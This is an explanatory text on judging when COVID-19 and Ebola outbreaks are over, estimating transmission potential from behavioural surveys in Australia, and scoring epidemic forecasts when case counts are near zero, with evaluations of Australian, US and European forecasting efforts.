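The World Health Organization uses a simpler rule for some diseases. It recommends declaring an Ebola outbreak over after 42 days without cases, which is twice the longest incubation period. *Real-time inference of the end of an outbreak* points out that this rule doesn't account for how many cases go unreported. Researchers have therefore developed methods that calculate the probability that each outbreak is over.

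*Estimation of end-of-outbreak probabilities* (Plank, Hart and colleagues, 2025) applies the renewal equation to all infections, including unreported ones. The method simulates 100,000 epidemics in parallel, giving each infection a fixed chance of being reported after a random delay. Each day, it compares the simulations with the number of cases actually reported, drops those that fit badly and copies those that fit well. The remaining simulations show how many unreported infections are consistent with the reports so far.

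In any one simulation, the probability of no further infections is

P₀ = e^(−Rγ)

Here γ is the remaining infectiousness of people already infected, where a typical newly infected person counts as one. If R is 1.5 and γ is 0.1, P₀ is 0.86. The overall estimate is the average across all simulations. Plank and colleagues take R from the two weeks before lockdown, since officials want to know what will happen once restrictions end. This avoids having to estimate R from a run of zero case counts, which the renewal equation can't do, but it assumes people will return to their old behaviour.

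An outbreak can also be "over" in the weaker sense that a few more people may catch the virus but the chain then fades out. If q is the probability that a chain started by one new case fades out, the chance of this is e^(−(1−q)Rγ). For the same R and γ, and k = 0.3, it is about 0.975. A government that wants to avoid another epidemic may care about this figure, but one that wants no further infections needs P₀. Plank and colleagues also calculate a stricter probability, that of no further infections and no further reports. It would suit a government worried about declaring an outbreak over the day before a late report arrives.

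They applied the method to New Zealand's first wave. The table shows when P₀ first reached 95 per cent, assuming that everyone is equally infectious.

| Share of infections reported | Average delay of 7.7 days | Average delay of 11.2 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 per cent | 6 June | 4 June |
| 70 per cent | 3 June | 30 May |
| 100 per cent | 1 June | 30 May |

All these dates fall before the government's declaration on 8 June. Longer delays lead to earlier dates because R was well below one, so infections had more time to fall after those reflected in the latest reports. If R had been above one, a longer delay would have hidden more growth. Allowing for a lot of superspreading (k = 0.2) moved the default date from 6 June to 30 May. Plank and colleagues add that superspreading also makes a surviving outbreak more likely to grow very fast, so a government might want a threshold higher than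 95 per cent.

They conclude that the date does not depend much on the share of infections reported. However, the lowest share they tried was 40 per cent of all infections, while the pessimistic scenario in 2020 assumed that testing found only 20 per cent of people with symptoms. They also assumed that the share stayed constant and that no more infected travellers arrived.

The improvement over older methods is clearer for Ebola. In a 2018 outbreak of 54 cases in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, P₀ reached 95 per cent between 22 and 30 July, depending on the assumptions. An earlier method by Thompson and colleagues put this date between 9 and 21 July. It assumed that every unreported case was infected by a reported one, so it left out chains that spread from one unreported case to another. That omission may not explain the whole difference, because the two studies also assumed different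 times between infections. Officials followed the 42-day rule and declared the outbreak over on 24 July.

### Checking a probability of elimination

If outbreaks are judged 95 per cent likely to be over, about one in twenty should turn out not to be, so a single surviving chain would not refute the estimate. Checking it properly means taking many outbreaks that modellers had given that probability and counting how many came back. Even twenty outbreaks, far more than the number of eliminations in New Zealand, would be too few for a reliable check. If the true probability were 82 per cent each time, there would still be about a one in ten chance that no more than one of the twenty came back.

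Researchers would also have to agree on when each outbreak ended. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *COVID 19 Resurgence Sixth Review of Alert Levels* (2020), dated 5 October, gave a probability of more than 95 per cent that the Auckland cluster was gone. Geoghegan and colleagues date that cluster's last case to 14 September, but Douglas and colleagues list one that a laboratory reported on 20 October. A late positive test may come from an old infection, so the October case does not show that the estimate was wrong. To judge the estimate, researchers would need to know when that person caught the virus and whether they could still pass it on.

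*Exact calculation of end-of-outbreak probabilities using contact tracing data* applied a different method to an Ebola outbreak and a Nipah virus outbreak. Just before the second case in each, the method gave probabilities of 0.96 and 0.98 that the outbreak was over. These apparent failures may have been unlikely events, or the assumptions about how the diseases spread may have been wrong. Such failures may also be overrepresented, because researchers are more likely to study an outbreak that grew than a single case that didn't spread.

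The inputs to the estimate are easier to test than the estimate itself. Plank and colleagues suggest community studies to measure what share of infections the authorities detect. If such a study found 15 per cent where the modellers had assumed 40 per cent, their estimated probability of elimination would be too high, even if the virus never returned.

### Transmission potential

Once the virus is gone, officials need to know how easily it would spread if it returned. In *A modelling approach to estimate the transmissibility of SARS-CoV-2*, Golding, Price and colleagues (2023) describe how they estimated this for every Australian state and territory each week from May 2020, using four kinds of data about behaviour and testing.

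- Mobility data from Google measured how much time people spent at home, at work, in shops, in parks and at public transport stations.
- Contact surveys, weekly from late May, asked how many people from outside their household respondents had met in the past 24 hours.
- Weekly surveys of precautions asked whether people kept 1.5 metres away from others. The team used the share who answered "always" as a stand-in for hand hygiene, masks and meeting outdoors.
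- Case records gave the time between a person's first symptoms and the official notification of their case, which shows how quickly infected people went into isolation.

The calculation separates infections within households from infections outside them. In simplified form,

TP = s × (H + N × c × m)

H and N are the numbers of people a case would infect inside and outside the household under normal behaviour. Relative to normal, c is the number of outside contacts and m is the risk per contact. The share of transmission that isolation fails to prevent is s. If H is 0.5 and N is 2.3, transmission potential is 2.8 with no precautions or isolation. It falls to about 1.2 if people halve their outside contacts, precautions cut the risk per contact by 30 per cent, and isolation prevents a tenth of transmission. The full model also lets household infections rise slightly when people spend more time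 at home.

All the changing quantities in this calculation can be estimated without a current outbreak. Where a state had too few cases to measure delays in detection, the team used a national estimate. But the method still depends on past cases. Surveys can't measure how much keeping 1.5 metres apart reduces the risk per contact, so the team estimated this from case data, attributing to precautions any fall in transmission that fewer contacts and faster detection didn't explain. They also used data from the first wave to estimate the basic risk of infection per hour of contact. Behavioural data can therefore replace case data for tracking week-to-week changes, but only after data from an earlier outbreak have been used to estimate how behaviour affects transmission.

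The model's first component, transmission potential, describes the whole population. The second is how far R among infected people deviates from transmission potential. Infected people may have more contacts than average, or contact tracers may have isolated them unusually quickly. The team assumed that this deviation varies smoothly over time and that R averages out to transmission potential in the long run.

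| Quantity | While the virus is spreading | When there are no cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transmission potential | Whether an epidemic would grow if it were established in the general population | Whether the virus could establish itself if it arrived |
| R | Whether the current outbreak is growing | Not applicable |
| Deviation | Whether current cases spread the virus faster or slower than expected | Not applicable |

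When there are only a few active cases, R is still defined but very uncertain. Golding and colleagues advise then using transmission potential to judge whether a new arrival could start an epidemic.

Britain also used behavioural data during its sustained epidemic. Researchers there ran contact surveys every fortnight from March 2020 and gave government advisers a similar number. In Britain this number supplemented estimates from case counts, whereas an Australian state with no cases had only the behavioural data.

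### Three Australian states

The team later estimated that Victoria's transmission potential was 1.07 (95 per cent interval 0.88 to 1.22) in late May 2020, when the virus escaped from quarantine there. From that number alone, an official might have expected slow growth or none, but R among active cases rose to 1.61 by mid-June. It stayed above transmission potential for months, even after strict lockdown had reduced transmission potential to 0.72 in August. The virus was spreading among people who could not easily keep their distance, including health workers, meat workers and residents of aged care homes and public housing.

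In New South Wales, transmission potential was just above one from late June to mid-October 2020, and several clusters began there. In each cluster, R first rose above transmission potential and then fell below it, meaning that later cases infected fewer people than the state's general behaviour implied. The team credited the public health response, since officials interviewed every case within 24 hours and reached every named contact within 48.

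Estimates of transmission potential could be very uncertain when officials needed them, as in South Australia. A leak from quarantine there in November 2020 ended a long period with almost no local cases. At the time, the team estimated transmission potential at 1.27 (interval 1.14 to 1.41). Their later analysis, with updated data and an improved model, gave 1.71 for the same date (interval 1.47 to 2.01). The intervals do not overlap, so the range published in November greatly understated the uncertainty. With k at 0.3, the revision raises the chance that a single case starts a lasting epidemic from about 10 per cent to 21 per cent.

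### The reviewers' objections

In the reviews published by *eLife*, Michael Plank, of the New Zealand modelling group, asked whether the gap in Victoria might mean that the model was underestimating transmission potential. Golding and colleagues replied that they could not rule this out, and added a sentence to the paper saying so. They also argued that other studies of the outbreak supported their explanation. Those studies are good evidence, but they don't rule out an underestimate, because the virus could have been spreading in crowded workplaces while the estimate for the general population was also too low.

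The other reviewer, Amy Hurford, objected to the term "micro-distancing" for the survey of precautions, since the virus spreads through the air and distance is only part of the risk. The authors renamed it "precautionary micro-behaviour". They said they used the 1.5-metre rule because it had been official advice throughout, so survey answers covered the whole period. The early surveys had no question about masks, but where the team could compare the two, mask wearing and distance keeping had tended to rise and fall together. This is a reasonable defence of the trend, but it would fail if people stopped keeping their distance and went on wearing masks, because the estimated risk would then rise too far.

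In a public review of *A modelling approach to estimate the transmissibility of SARS-CoV-2*, Hurford also raised the resources needed to collect the data. The method needs regular surveys, while a country with local cases can estimate R from little more than a list of case dates. Hurford named the Pacific Islands and northern Canada as places that needed such an estimate but had fewer resources than Australia. The authors replied that other countries could add or remove parts of the model to suit their data, but they did not test how much accuracy a smaller version would lose.

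Plank also asked how the survey and mobility data fitted together. The authors explained that they estimated contact rates first and then entered the average into the main model as if it were exact. They said that carrying the uncertainty through would have made the model too slow for weekly use but would have changed the results little. The surveys also excluded people under 18 and could not reach people without internet access or with limited English. The authors had no equivalent survey from before the pandemic to define normal behaviour.

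### Checking transmission potential

Golding and colleagues describe one possible test. If the virus spread widely, the people infected would come to resemble the general population, and R should move towards transmission potential. Australia had no such epidemic in 2020. By the time Delta and Omicron spread widely, the team had added new variants and vaccination to the model, so those additions could have caused a mismatch.

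The deviation component makes the method harder to refute. The team inferred that the virus was in high-contact groups in Victoria, where R was above transmission potential, and that contact tracing was good in New South Wales, where R was below it. Both explanations are plausible and have outside support, but the model could have fitted almost any value of R by adjusting the deviation. A fairer test would fix transmission potential before an outbreak begins, state in advance which groups or responses should push R above or below it, and then compare those predictions with the observed R.

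Government action also interferes with that test. South Australia imposed a strict three-day lockdown soon after the November leak, partly because of the team's analysis, and the outbreak of more than 20 cases was over by mid-December. Its size is therefore little evidence of whether 1.27 or 1.71 was closer to the truth. Transmission potential can still be checked indirectly, because Australian forecasters used it as an input to some of their models, and those models' forecasts could be compared with later case counts.

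## How forecasts of near-zero counts are scored

Researchers check a forecast with a scoring rule, a formula that turns the forecast and the later case count into a single number. The usual rules remain valid when almost every count is zero, but the scores become much harder to interpret.

Suppose that every four weeks, two forecasters predict the number of new cases in a region that has none, and that the only possible outcomes are zero and 100. Forecaster A says there will certainly be zero. Forecaster B gives a 97.5 per cent chance of zero and a 2.5 per cent chance of 100.

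### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. It is strictly proper if any other report gives a worse expected score. Some rules that look sensible are not proper. One example is a rule whose penalty is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever did not happen. Under this rule, someone who believes that an outbreak has a 2.5 per cent chance can expect a penalty of about 0.049 for reporting that probability, but only 0.025 for reporting zero. Forecasters would therefore have a reason to hide small risks.

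The Brier score avoids this by squaring the probability. If the true chance is p and the forecaster states q, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster cannot change p(1 − p), and (q − p)² is smallest when q equals p.

### The CRPS and three related measures

The Continuous Ranked Probability Score (CRPS) extends the Brier score from a single event to a whole range of counts. For whole numbers, the formula is

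CRPS(F, y) = Σ [F(x) − 1(x ≥ y)]²

Here y is the actual count, F(x) is the forecast probability of x cases or fewer, and 1(x ≥ y) equals one if x is at least y and zero otherwise. The sum runs over x = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The score is measured in cases. A perfect forecast scores zero, and a single-number forecast scores the size of its error. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) describe the CRPS in *Forecaster's Dilemma* as the Brier score added up over every possible threshold.

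If there is no outbreak, A scores 0 and B scores 100 × 0.025², or 0.0625. If there is one, A scores 100 and B scores 100 × 0.975², or about 95.1. Each score is 100 times the forecast's Brier score, so B does better on average whenever the true chance of an outbreak is above 1.25 per cent, halfway between the two forecasts.

Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) point out in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* that, under the Brier score, a forecast of zero scores better on average than any forecast that is more than twice the true chance. If the true chance is 1 per cent, A scores better on average than B, even though A rules out an event that should happen about once every eight years.

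Moss and colleagues assessed the Australian forecasts with the CRPS and three other measures:

- Skill score = (reference CRPS − forecast CRPS) / reference CRPS. One is perfect, zero matches the reference forecast, and a negative value is worse than the reference.
- Coverage = outcomes inside the interval / all outcomes. About 95 per cent of outcomes should fall inside a forecaster's 95 per cent intervals.
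- Bias = 1 − [F(y) + F(y − 1)]. A value of −1 means the whole forecast was too low, +1 means it was all too high, and zero means it was balanced.

### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. As a penalty, it is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. B's penalty is 0.025 in a quiet period and 3.7 in an outbreak. A has no penalty until the first outbreak, after which its total penalty is infinite, however accurate its later forecasts are.

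Serafini and colleagues suggest that the logarithmic score may suit alarm systems, where overconfidence can put lives at risk. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, prefer the CRPS and similar scores for COVID-19, because forecasters will often miss badly when an epidemic is so hard to predict. The CRPS also gives credit for being close. If B had put the 2.5 per cent on 90 cases and 100 occurred, B's CRPS would rise only from 95.1 to 95.6, but the logarithmic penalty would be infinite. Forecasts made from simulations often give zero probability to some possible counts. *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (2018) warns that the logarithmic score is infinite if none of the simulated counts equals the observed one.

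FluSight, a US influenza forecasting challenge, capped the penalty at 10. Bracher and colleagues note that the capped score is no longer proper, which means that forecasters don't always get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. With this cap, a forecaster who thinks an outbreak has less than about a 1 in 8,000 chance can expect a better score by forecasting zero.

### Scoring on a log scale

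Scoring on a log scale is different from using the log score. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) replaces every forecast and observed count with log(count + 1) before calculating the CRPS, so the score measures relative error. Predicting 1,000 cases when 2,000 occur gives a penalty of 0.69, and so does predicting 10,000 when 20,000 occur. For large counts, the score also measures how well a forecaster predicted the epidemic's growth rate.

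| Penalty | A, no outbreak | B, no outbreak | A, outbreak | B, outbreak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CRPS | 0 | 0.0625 | 100 | 95.1 |
| CRPS on the log scale | 0 | 0.003 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Logarithmic score | 0 | 0.025 | infinite | 3.7 |

On the log scale, A's penalty for missing the outbreak falls from 100 to about 4.6, but penalties for errors at high case counts shrink much more. The penalty for missing this outbreak is a tenth of the penalty for predicting 1,000 cases when 2,000 occur on the ordinary scale, and nearly seven times that penalty on the log scale. Log scoring therefore gives new outbreaks more weight in a forecaster's overall record. It does not help in choosing between A and B, because it shrinks both their penalties by the same factor and leaves the break-even chance at 1.25 per cent.

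Bracher and colleagues argue that scores should give large counts more weight, so that forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur is penalized more than forecasting two when four occur. Bosse and colleagues reply that decision-makers may care especially about cases starting to rise from a low level. The second argument is stronger under elimination, because governments need warning while an outbreak is still small.

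However, log scores near zero depend heavily on the number added to each count before taking the logarithm. Adding 10 instead of 1 would cut A's penalty from 4.6 to 2.4, and adding 0.001 would raise it to 11.5. With the usual 1, predicting zero when one case appears receives about the same penalty as predicting 1,000 when 2,000 occur. Bosse and colleagues acknowledge that evaluation on this scale is unreliable when counts are zero or very small.

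### How many forecasts it takes to judge a rare event

Suppose B is exactly right and the true chance of an outbreak in any four-week period is 2.5 per cent. There is then a 36 per cent chance (0.975⁴⁰) of no outbreak in 40 independent periods, in which case A would have the better CRPS in every period. Forty periods is about three years, longer than either New Zealand or Australia maintained elimination.

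One outbreak makes up for 79 quiet periods in B's total score. Even so, A has a 28 per cent chance of still being ahead after 100 periods, 12 per cent after 200 and 3 per cent after 500. An evaluator who wants a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one outbreak needs 119 periods, or about nine years. For any event with a small chance p of occurring in each period, the number of periods needed is about 3/p.

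It takes even longer to show that B's lead is more than luck. The usual test, Diebold-Mariano, compares the average difference between two forecasters' scores with its standard error. B's expected lead is 0.0625 per period, with a standard deviation of 0.78, so the average lead would reach about twice its standard error only after about 600 periods, containing about 15 outbreaks. Under the logarithmic score, a single outbreak would refute A's certainty that none will occur. But if A had said 0.1 per cent instead of zero, telling the two forecasters apart would still take about 300 periods.

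Serafini and colleagues found a similar difficulty with earthquakes. They compared forecasts of 0.1 per cent and 0.033 per cent across 10,000 small areas, and preferred one only if a 95 per cent confidence interval for the score difference excluded zero. This meant preferring the higher forecast if more than 12 areas had an earthquake, the lower one if fewer than two did, and neither in between. If the higher forecast were exactly right, the expected number would be 10, and the chance of seeing more than 12 would be only about one in five. In simulations reported in *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?* (2025), adding observations without adding events did not make statistical tests more powerful, so a long record without events is much less informative than its length suggests.

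Forecasters sometimes behave like A. Moss, Price and colleagues deliberately gave no chance in their 2020 model to new infections arriving in states that had eliminated the virus, as they explain in *Forecasting COVID-19 activity in Australia to support pandemic response* (2023). They considered the daily chance so low that including it would only have widened the outermost intervals. This was reasonable for predicting daily counts, but it made the forecasts unsuitable as warnings of a new outbreak.

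### Coverage and skill scores at zero

Coverage cannot distinguish A from B. A 95 per cent interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile. Since B gives zero cases a probability of 97.5 per cent, both ends of its interval are zero, as are A's. B's 50 per cent interval also runs from zero to zero. If B were right, that interval would contain 97.5 per cent of outcomes, which evaluators would normally take as a sign that the forecasts were much too wide.

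The format for submitting forecasts can also hide small risks. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub asked each team for 23 percentiles, the highest of them the 99th. A team that gave an outbreak a 0.9 per cent chance would have to enter zero for all 23, and any scoring rule would then give it the same score as a team that thought an outbreak impossible.

A more basic problem with skill scores is that the formula divides by the reference score. If A is the reference, B's skill is undefined in every quiet period. If B is the reference, A's skill is a perfect 1 in every quiet period and −0.05 in an outbreak. Over 39 quiet periods and one outbreak, A's average skill is 0.97, even though its total CRPS is worse than B's (100 against 97.5). Calculating skill from the totals gives −0.03, which at least ranks the two correctly. Bosse and colleagues note that skill scores are not strictly proper even in ordinary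 use. This does harm when most reference scores are close to zero, although researchers generally treat it as harmless in ordinary use.

### Why evaluators should not score only the outbreaks

Leaving out the zeros rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who always predicted 100 cases would score well in large outbreaks, and the bad scores from periods without cases would not count. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. In one of their simulations, an ideal forecaster had an average CRPS of 0.46 (lower is better), against 2.05 for an "extremist" who shifted every forecast far upwards. When they scored only the highest 5 per cent of outcomes, the extremist did better, with 0.79 against the ideal forecaster's 0.96.

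This matters for the Australian rankings, which cover only days with at least one reported case. The teams had no obvious reason to exaggerate, but leaving out days with no reported cases tends to favour models that expected some cases over models that expected none. Evaluators can safely group forecasts by what the forecaster predicted, because predictions are made before the outcome is known. Moss, Price and colleagues also grouped their 2020 forecasts this way, using the median number of cases predicted.

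### Remedies and their costs

Forecasters can state the probability that cases will pass a threshold, such as ten cases within four weeks, and evaluators can then score that probability with the Brier or logarithmic rule. This makes small risks visible, and a forecaster who expected 90 cases no longer gets an infinite penalty when 100 occur. However, outbreaks of 11 and 1,000 cases count the same, and someone has to choose the threshold in advance. Lerch and colleagues describe a proper version of the CRPS that gives extra weight to high thresholds and still takes outbreak size into account. But in their simulations, tests based on weighted scores were generally no better at distinguishing between forecasters than tests based on unweighted scores.

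Pooling regions provides more trials. Australia's eight states and territories would supply 119 four-week periods in about 14 months, while a single one would need nine years. But outbreaks in different states may not be independent, because an infected traveller can carry the virus from one to another. Bracher and colleagues say that the Diebold-Mariano test has no widely accepted extension for such dependence. Pooling can also hide a forecaster's repeated failure in one state behind good results in the other seven.

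A third option is to score forecasts of when an outbreak starts. Evaluators might define the start as five local cases within a week, after at least 28 days without any, and ask for the probability that an outbreak starts in each of the next four weeks. This directly tests early warning and its timing. However, late reports can change the start date after forecasters have submitted their probabilities, and there are still few outbreaks to score. The score also doesn't measure how large the outbreak becomes, so evaluators would still need the CRPS once cases appear.

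## How the real-time forecasts performed at zero, low and high case counts

Australia's forecasters made weekly predictions through long spells of zero cases, an outbreak that lockdown ended, and several very large waves. Two papers later evaluated these forecasts. Moss and colleagues (2023) cover one model from May to October 2020, and Moss and colleagues (2026) cover four teams and their combined forecast from July 2020 to December 2022. In both papers, forecasters scored their own work, although the 2023 team published its code and forecasts for others to check.

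### The 2020 model

The 2023 paper evaluates a University of Melbourne model, adapted from one that had forecast seasonal influenza since 2015. Each week the model predicted daily local cases for the next 28 days in each of Australia's eight states and territories. It is a compartmental model with two exposed and two infectious stages, and its simulated outbreaks can die out because it includes randomness.

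The team fitted the model to case counts with a particle filter. For each state, they ran 2,000 simulated epidemics, each with its own starting date and path for the reproduction number. As each day's count came in, simulations that matched it gained weight. When a few simulations held most of the weight, the team dropped those with low weight and copied those with high weight. They then ran the resulting set forward 28 days and used the spread of results as the forecast.

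At the start of a forecast, the simulated virus spread at the rate estimated for current cases. Over the following weeks, the rate moved towards transmission potential, which Golding and colleagues estimated for the general population from behavioural data. The rate shifted too quickly, but the forecasts were worse when the team kept it fixed.

The latest case counts were always incomplete because of reporting delays. Using them, with a correction for missing cases, improved the forecasts on average but slightly worsened them on days with one to nine cases, when a correction of a single case is a large relative change.

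### Skill by number of cases

Moss and colleagues compared the model with a simple benchmark, which assumed that future daily counts would follow the same distribution as the counts reported so far in that state. The model beat the benchmark by more on days with no cases or at least ten than on days with one to nine.

The model scored well at zero cases because, once a state had no infections, nearly every simulation stayed at zero, while the benchmark still allowed for a return to the counts of March and April. The benchmark outperformed the model at every horizon in the Northern Territory, where past counts were an extremely good guide to future ones. In South Australia and Tasmania, the model outperformed the benchmark only for forecasts one week ahead.

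At ten or more cases, the model had a different advantage. Its skill was high partly because the benchmark it was compared with did so badly. Victoria, which had 96 per cent of Australia's local cases during the study, had a second wave far larger than anything before it, and the benchmark did not include the actual counts among its possible outcomes.

Days with one to nine cases made up 18 per cent of the observations, mostly in states that never had a sustained epidemic. At such counts an outbreak may either die out or grow. If R is 1.5 and k is 0.3, an outbreak of five cases dies out about 40 per cent of the time. The model rightly included large outbreaks among its simulations, but governments usually stopped transmission before one developed. The benchmark predicted a narrow range of low counts and was often right. In Queensland, for instance, which had one to five cases a day from July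 to September, the model beat the benchmark up to two weeks ahead but did worse at longer horizons because it allowed for a sustained rise that did not happen.

Even a perfect model would have modest skill in this range, because the outcome itself is uncertain. Officials may also prefer a forecast that includes the possibility of a large outbreak to one that scores slightly better by leaving it out.

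### Separating the chance of a new arrival from its consequences

The forecasts for states with no cases left out the chance that the virus would return. The model allowed roughly a 5 per cent chance of a stray reported case on any day, so that one unexpected case would not contradict every simulation, but a stray case could not infect anyone in the model.

If a state reported a case after a long gap, such as 28 days, the team added new infections to the simulations, dated five days before the report. The model assumed that testing found 80 per cent of infections, so the team added 1.25 infections for each fully reported case. Transmission potential then gave an estimate of how fast the virus might spread, before there were enough cases to estimate R.

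This separates the question of whether the virus will arrive, which depends on borders, quarantine and infection elsewhere, from the question of what will happen if it does, which depends on local behaviour and immunity. If there is a 10 per cent chance of a leak from quarantine in the next four weeks, and a 17 per cent chance that a leak starts an epidemic, the overall risk is 1.7 per cent. The weekly forecast for a state with no cases gave neither probability, although Moss and colleagues also gave the authorities separate assessments of what repeated arrivals might do.

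Including arrivals would have added little, since the model could only have reproduced the rate the team put in. But without them, a forecast of zero meant "zero unless the virus gets in", and a reader could easily miss that condition.

### Victoria's second wave

Victoria averaged 5.6 cases a day in May 2020. The forecasts made that month gave local extinction as the most likely outcome and did not include a large outbreak. A later genomic study partly supported them, finding that the state had come close to eliminating the virus. But infection control had failed in hotel quarantine, and a new cluster appeared at the end of May. The forecasts seem to have been about right for the chains of infection already in the community, but the second wave came from a new chain that the model could not have predicted.

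By late June there were more than 60 cases a day. The forecast of 24 June was the first to include a large outbreak in its 95 per cent interval, which implies a chance of at least one in 40. A large outbreak first became likely in the forecast of 1 July. Its median passed 100 cases a day, and the top of its 50 per cent interval matched later counts well. The model therefore predicted the wave about a month after the cluster appeared, though before most of the growth.

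The next week's forecast, made on 8 July, was badly wrong, and even its 95 per cent interval was too low. The model predicted a continuing decline because reported cases had appeared to fall between 25 and 30 June. Later data showed many more cases on those days, so a better model of transmission would not have fixed the error. The team had corrected for reporting delays, but it used delays measured in earlier weeks, and it suspects that record case numbers had since slowed laboratories, contact tracers or reporting.

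The forecasts of 15 July and 5 August did much better, with every later count inside the 50 per cent interval. Those of 22 and 29 July were too low after the peak. The outer intervals were extremely wide throughout. On 22 July the upper limit for four weeks ahead was 45,000 cases a day, while the lower limits typically reached zero after about two weeks. Intervals this wide are almost certain to contain the outcome but are too wide for a hospital to use in planning.

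### When Victoria could ease restrictions

The team estimated the chance that Victoria would reach one of its 14-day thresholds by a given date as the share of simulations that had reached it by then. The table gives the probabilities for the date Victoria actually reached each threshold.

| 14-day average | Date reached | Date of forecast | Days ahead | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
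| 50 cases or fewer | 13 September | 19 August | 25 | 47% |
| 50 cases or fewer | 13 September | 26 August | 18 | 64% |
| 25 cases or fewer | 22 September | 26 August | 27 | 64% |
| 10 cases or fewer | 9 October | 23 September | 16 | 68% |
| 5 cases or fewer | 21 October | 23 September | 28 | 73% |

The ten-case threshold was the hardest to predict. Three weeks beforehand, the model gave a 23 per cent chance of reaching it by 9 October, and a week later it gave 68 per cent. Daily counts were close to ten at the time, so small changes in the data changed the forecast substantially.

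These forecasts were useful because they gave officials a probability for the exact event on which policy depended, but they are weak evidence of accuracy. All four thresholds belong to one decline in cases, and the table includes only dates on which the event had happened, so a forecaster who always said 100 per cent would look better on it. A fair test would also score the probabilities for earlier dates, when Victoria had not yet reached the threshold.

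### Four teams and one combined forecast

The 2026 paper covers about 100,000 predictions, but far fewer separate tests. The predictions come from the individual teams' forecasts and from 876 combined forecasts, one for each state in each week, each with 28 daily predictions. Errors on neighbouring days are closely related, because a forecast that misses a peak is usually wrong for many days in a row.

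Three of the four teams used mechanistic models, which represent how infection spreads. The University of Melbourne and the government's Defence Science and Technology Group used stochastic compartmental models, and the University of Adelaide used a branching process. The fourth team, at Monash University, used a statistical model. Each team submitted 2,000 simulated case curves per state, and the consortium drew equally from the four sets to form an ensemble.

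The members also reviewed each other's forecasts every week and left out any that seemed unreliable. This probably improved the ensemble, and it let the forecasters explain unusual results to officials. The forecasting record therefore reflects the consortium's judgement as well as its models.

Moss and colleagues found that, on days with at least one case, the ensemble was among the best two forecasts 67 per cent of the time and among the best three 99 per cent, though it was rarely the best. No team reliably outperformed it, and past rankings did not predict future ones. Victoria in 2020 shows why averaging helped. Before the August peak, the Melbourne model predicted too much growth, and its average skill relative to the ensemble was −0.37. After the peak, it correctly predicted a sustained decline while the other two models' forecasts stayed too high, and its skill was 0.31.

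During long spells of zero cases, the mechanistic models performed much better than the ensemble, with median skill of 0.75 to 0.97. At other times they performed worse than the ensemble, with medians of −0.07 for Melbourne, −0.14 for Defence and −0.19 for Adelaide. The Monash model's median was 0.002, practically level with the ensemble.

The size of the mechanistic models' lead at zero cases is misleading, because the median skill hardly reflects the rare days when a case appears. Suppose two mechanistic models each give a 1 per cent chance of one case tomorrow and a statistical model gives 10 per cent. The ensemble of all three then gives 4 per cent. The scores depend on the square of the error, so if no case appears, the mechanistic models' penalty is one sixteenth of the ensemble's and their skill is 0.94. If a case does appear, their skill is only −0.06, but the difference in penalty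 is about 39 times as large as when none appears.

In this example, the mechanistic models' forecast is better if the true chance of a case is below 2.5 per cent, and the ensemble's is better if it is higher. The Australian medians therefore show that the mechanistic models gave zero cases a higher probability on days when there were none, but not which forecast would have given better warning of an outbreak.

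### The Delta and Omicron waves

Before and during Delta, the ensemble's intervals were close to the right width, with almost exactly half of the outcomes falling inside the 50 per cent intervals. Correctly predicted zeros would raise that share well above half, so it probably reflects mainly days with cases. The forecasts for New South Wales and Victoria during Delta had lower errors than those for Victoria's 2020 wave, even though the Delta outbreaks were much larger.

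The ensemble performed worst during the first Omicron wave, from January to March 2022. It first predicted too few cases and then too many, its prediction intervals were too narrow, and it placed the peak one to two weeks too late. Vaccines protected less well against Omicron than the mechanistic models assumed, the share of infections detected by testing was changing fast, and school holidays reduced contact between people. Two teams tried different assumptions about testing and immunity, hoping to produce a smaller and earlier peak. When they refitted their models to the data, other parameters shifted to compensate and the forecasts barely changed. Case counts from before a peak can fit several explanations that imply very different peaks.

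Officials still found some value in these forecasts, because a prediction that cases would fall within weeks was reassuring even with the date wrong.

The best forecast of a turning point came in June 2022. On 11 June, using case counts up to the end of May, the ensemble predicted falling cases in every state. Five days later, the teams received genomic data from New South Wales and used it to estimate how much faster the new BA.5 variant spread than its predecessors. They added this estimate to the mechanistic models, and the next forecasts predicted rising cases everywhere, although total cases were not yet rising. Cases began to rise later that month and peaked in July.

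This is one success that the forecasters chose to highlight, but it is unusually clear evidence of the value of data, because a known new input reversed the forecast within days. Total cases can keep falling while one variant declines and a faster one grows, so the total alone gives little basis for predicting a rise. In this case, forecasters with thousands of cases a day needed data other than case counts just as much as forecasters with no cases did.

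Forecasts for later weeks were also less accurate. The ensemble's average score on the log scale, where higher is worse, rose from 0.18 for the first week to 0.50 for the fourth. For a forecast of a single number, 0.50 would mean predicting about 65 per cent too many cases or 40 per cent too few. The forecasts tended to be too low two to four weeks before a peak and too high within a week of it.

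### The American and European forecast hubs

The United States and Europe had sustained epidemics and many more forecasters. Each set up a hub that collected forecasts in a standard format and combined them. Both scored forecasts mainly with the weighted interval score, a version of the CRPS for forecasts given as a set of percentiles.

*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million predictions of weekly cases. For states and territories, only seven models beat a baseline that carried the latest count forward. During the growth phases of the 2020 winter wave, Delta and Omicron, fewer than half of the reported counts fell inside the 95 per cent prediction intervals. Coverage was best at the low points between waves. After repeated failures during surges, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped publishing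 case forecasts in December 2021.

*The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* records that in September 2021 the hub dropped case forecasts beyond one week and hospital forecasts beyond 14 days from its main ensemble because they were unreliable. It kept forecasting deaths four weeks ahead.

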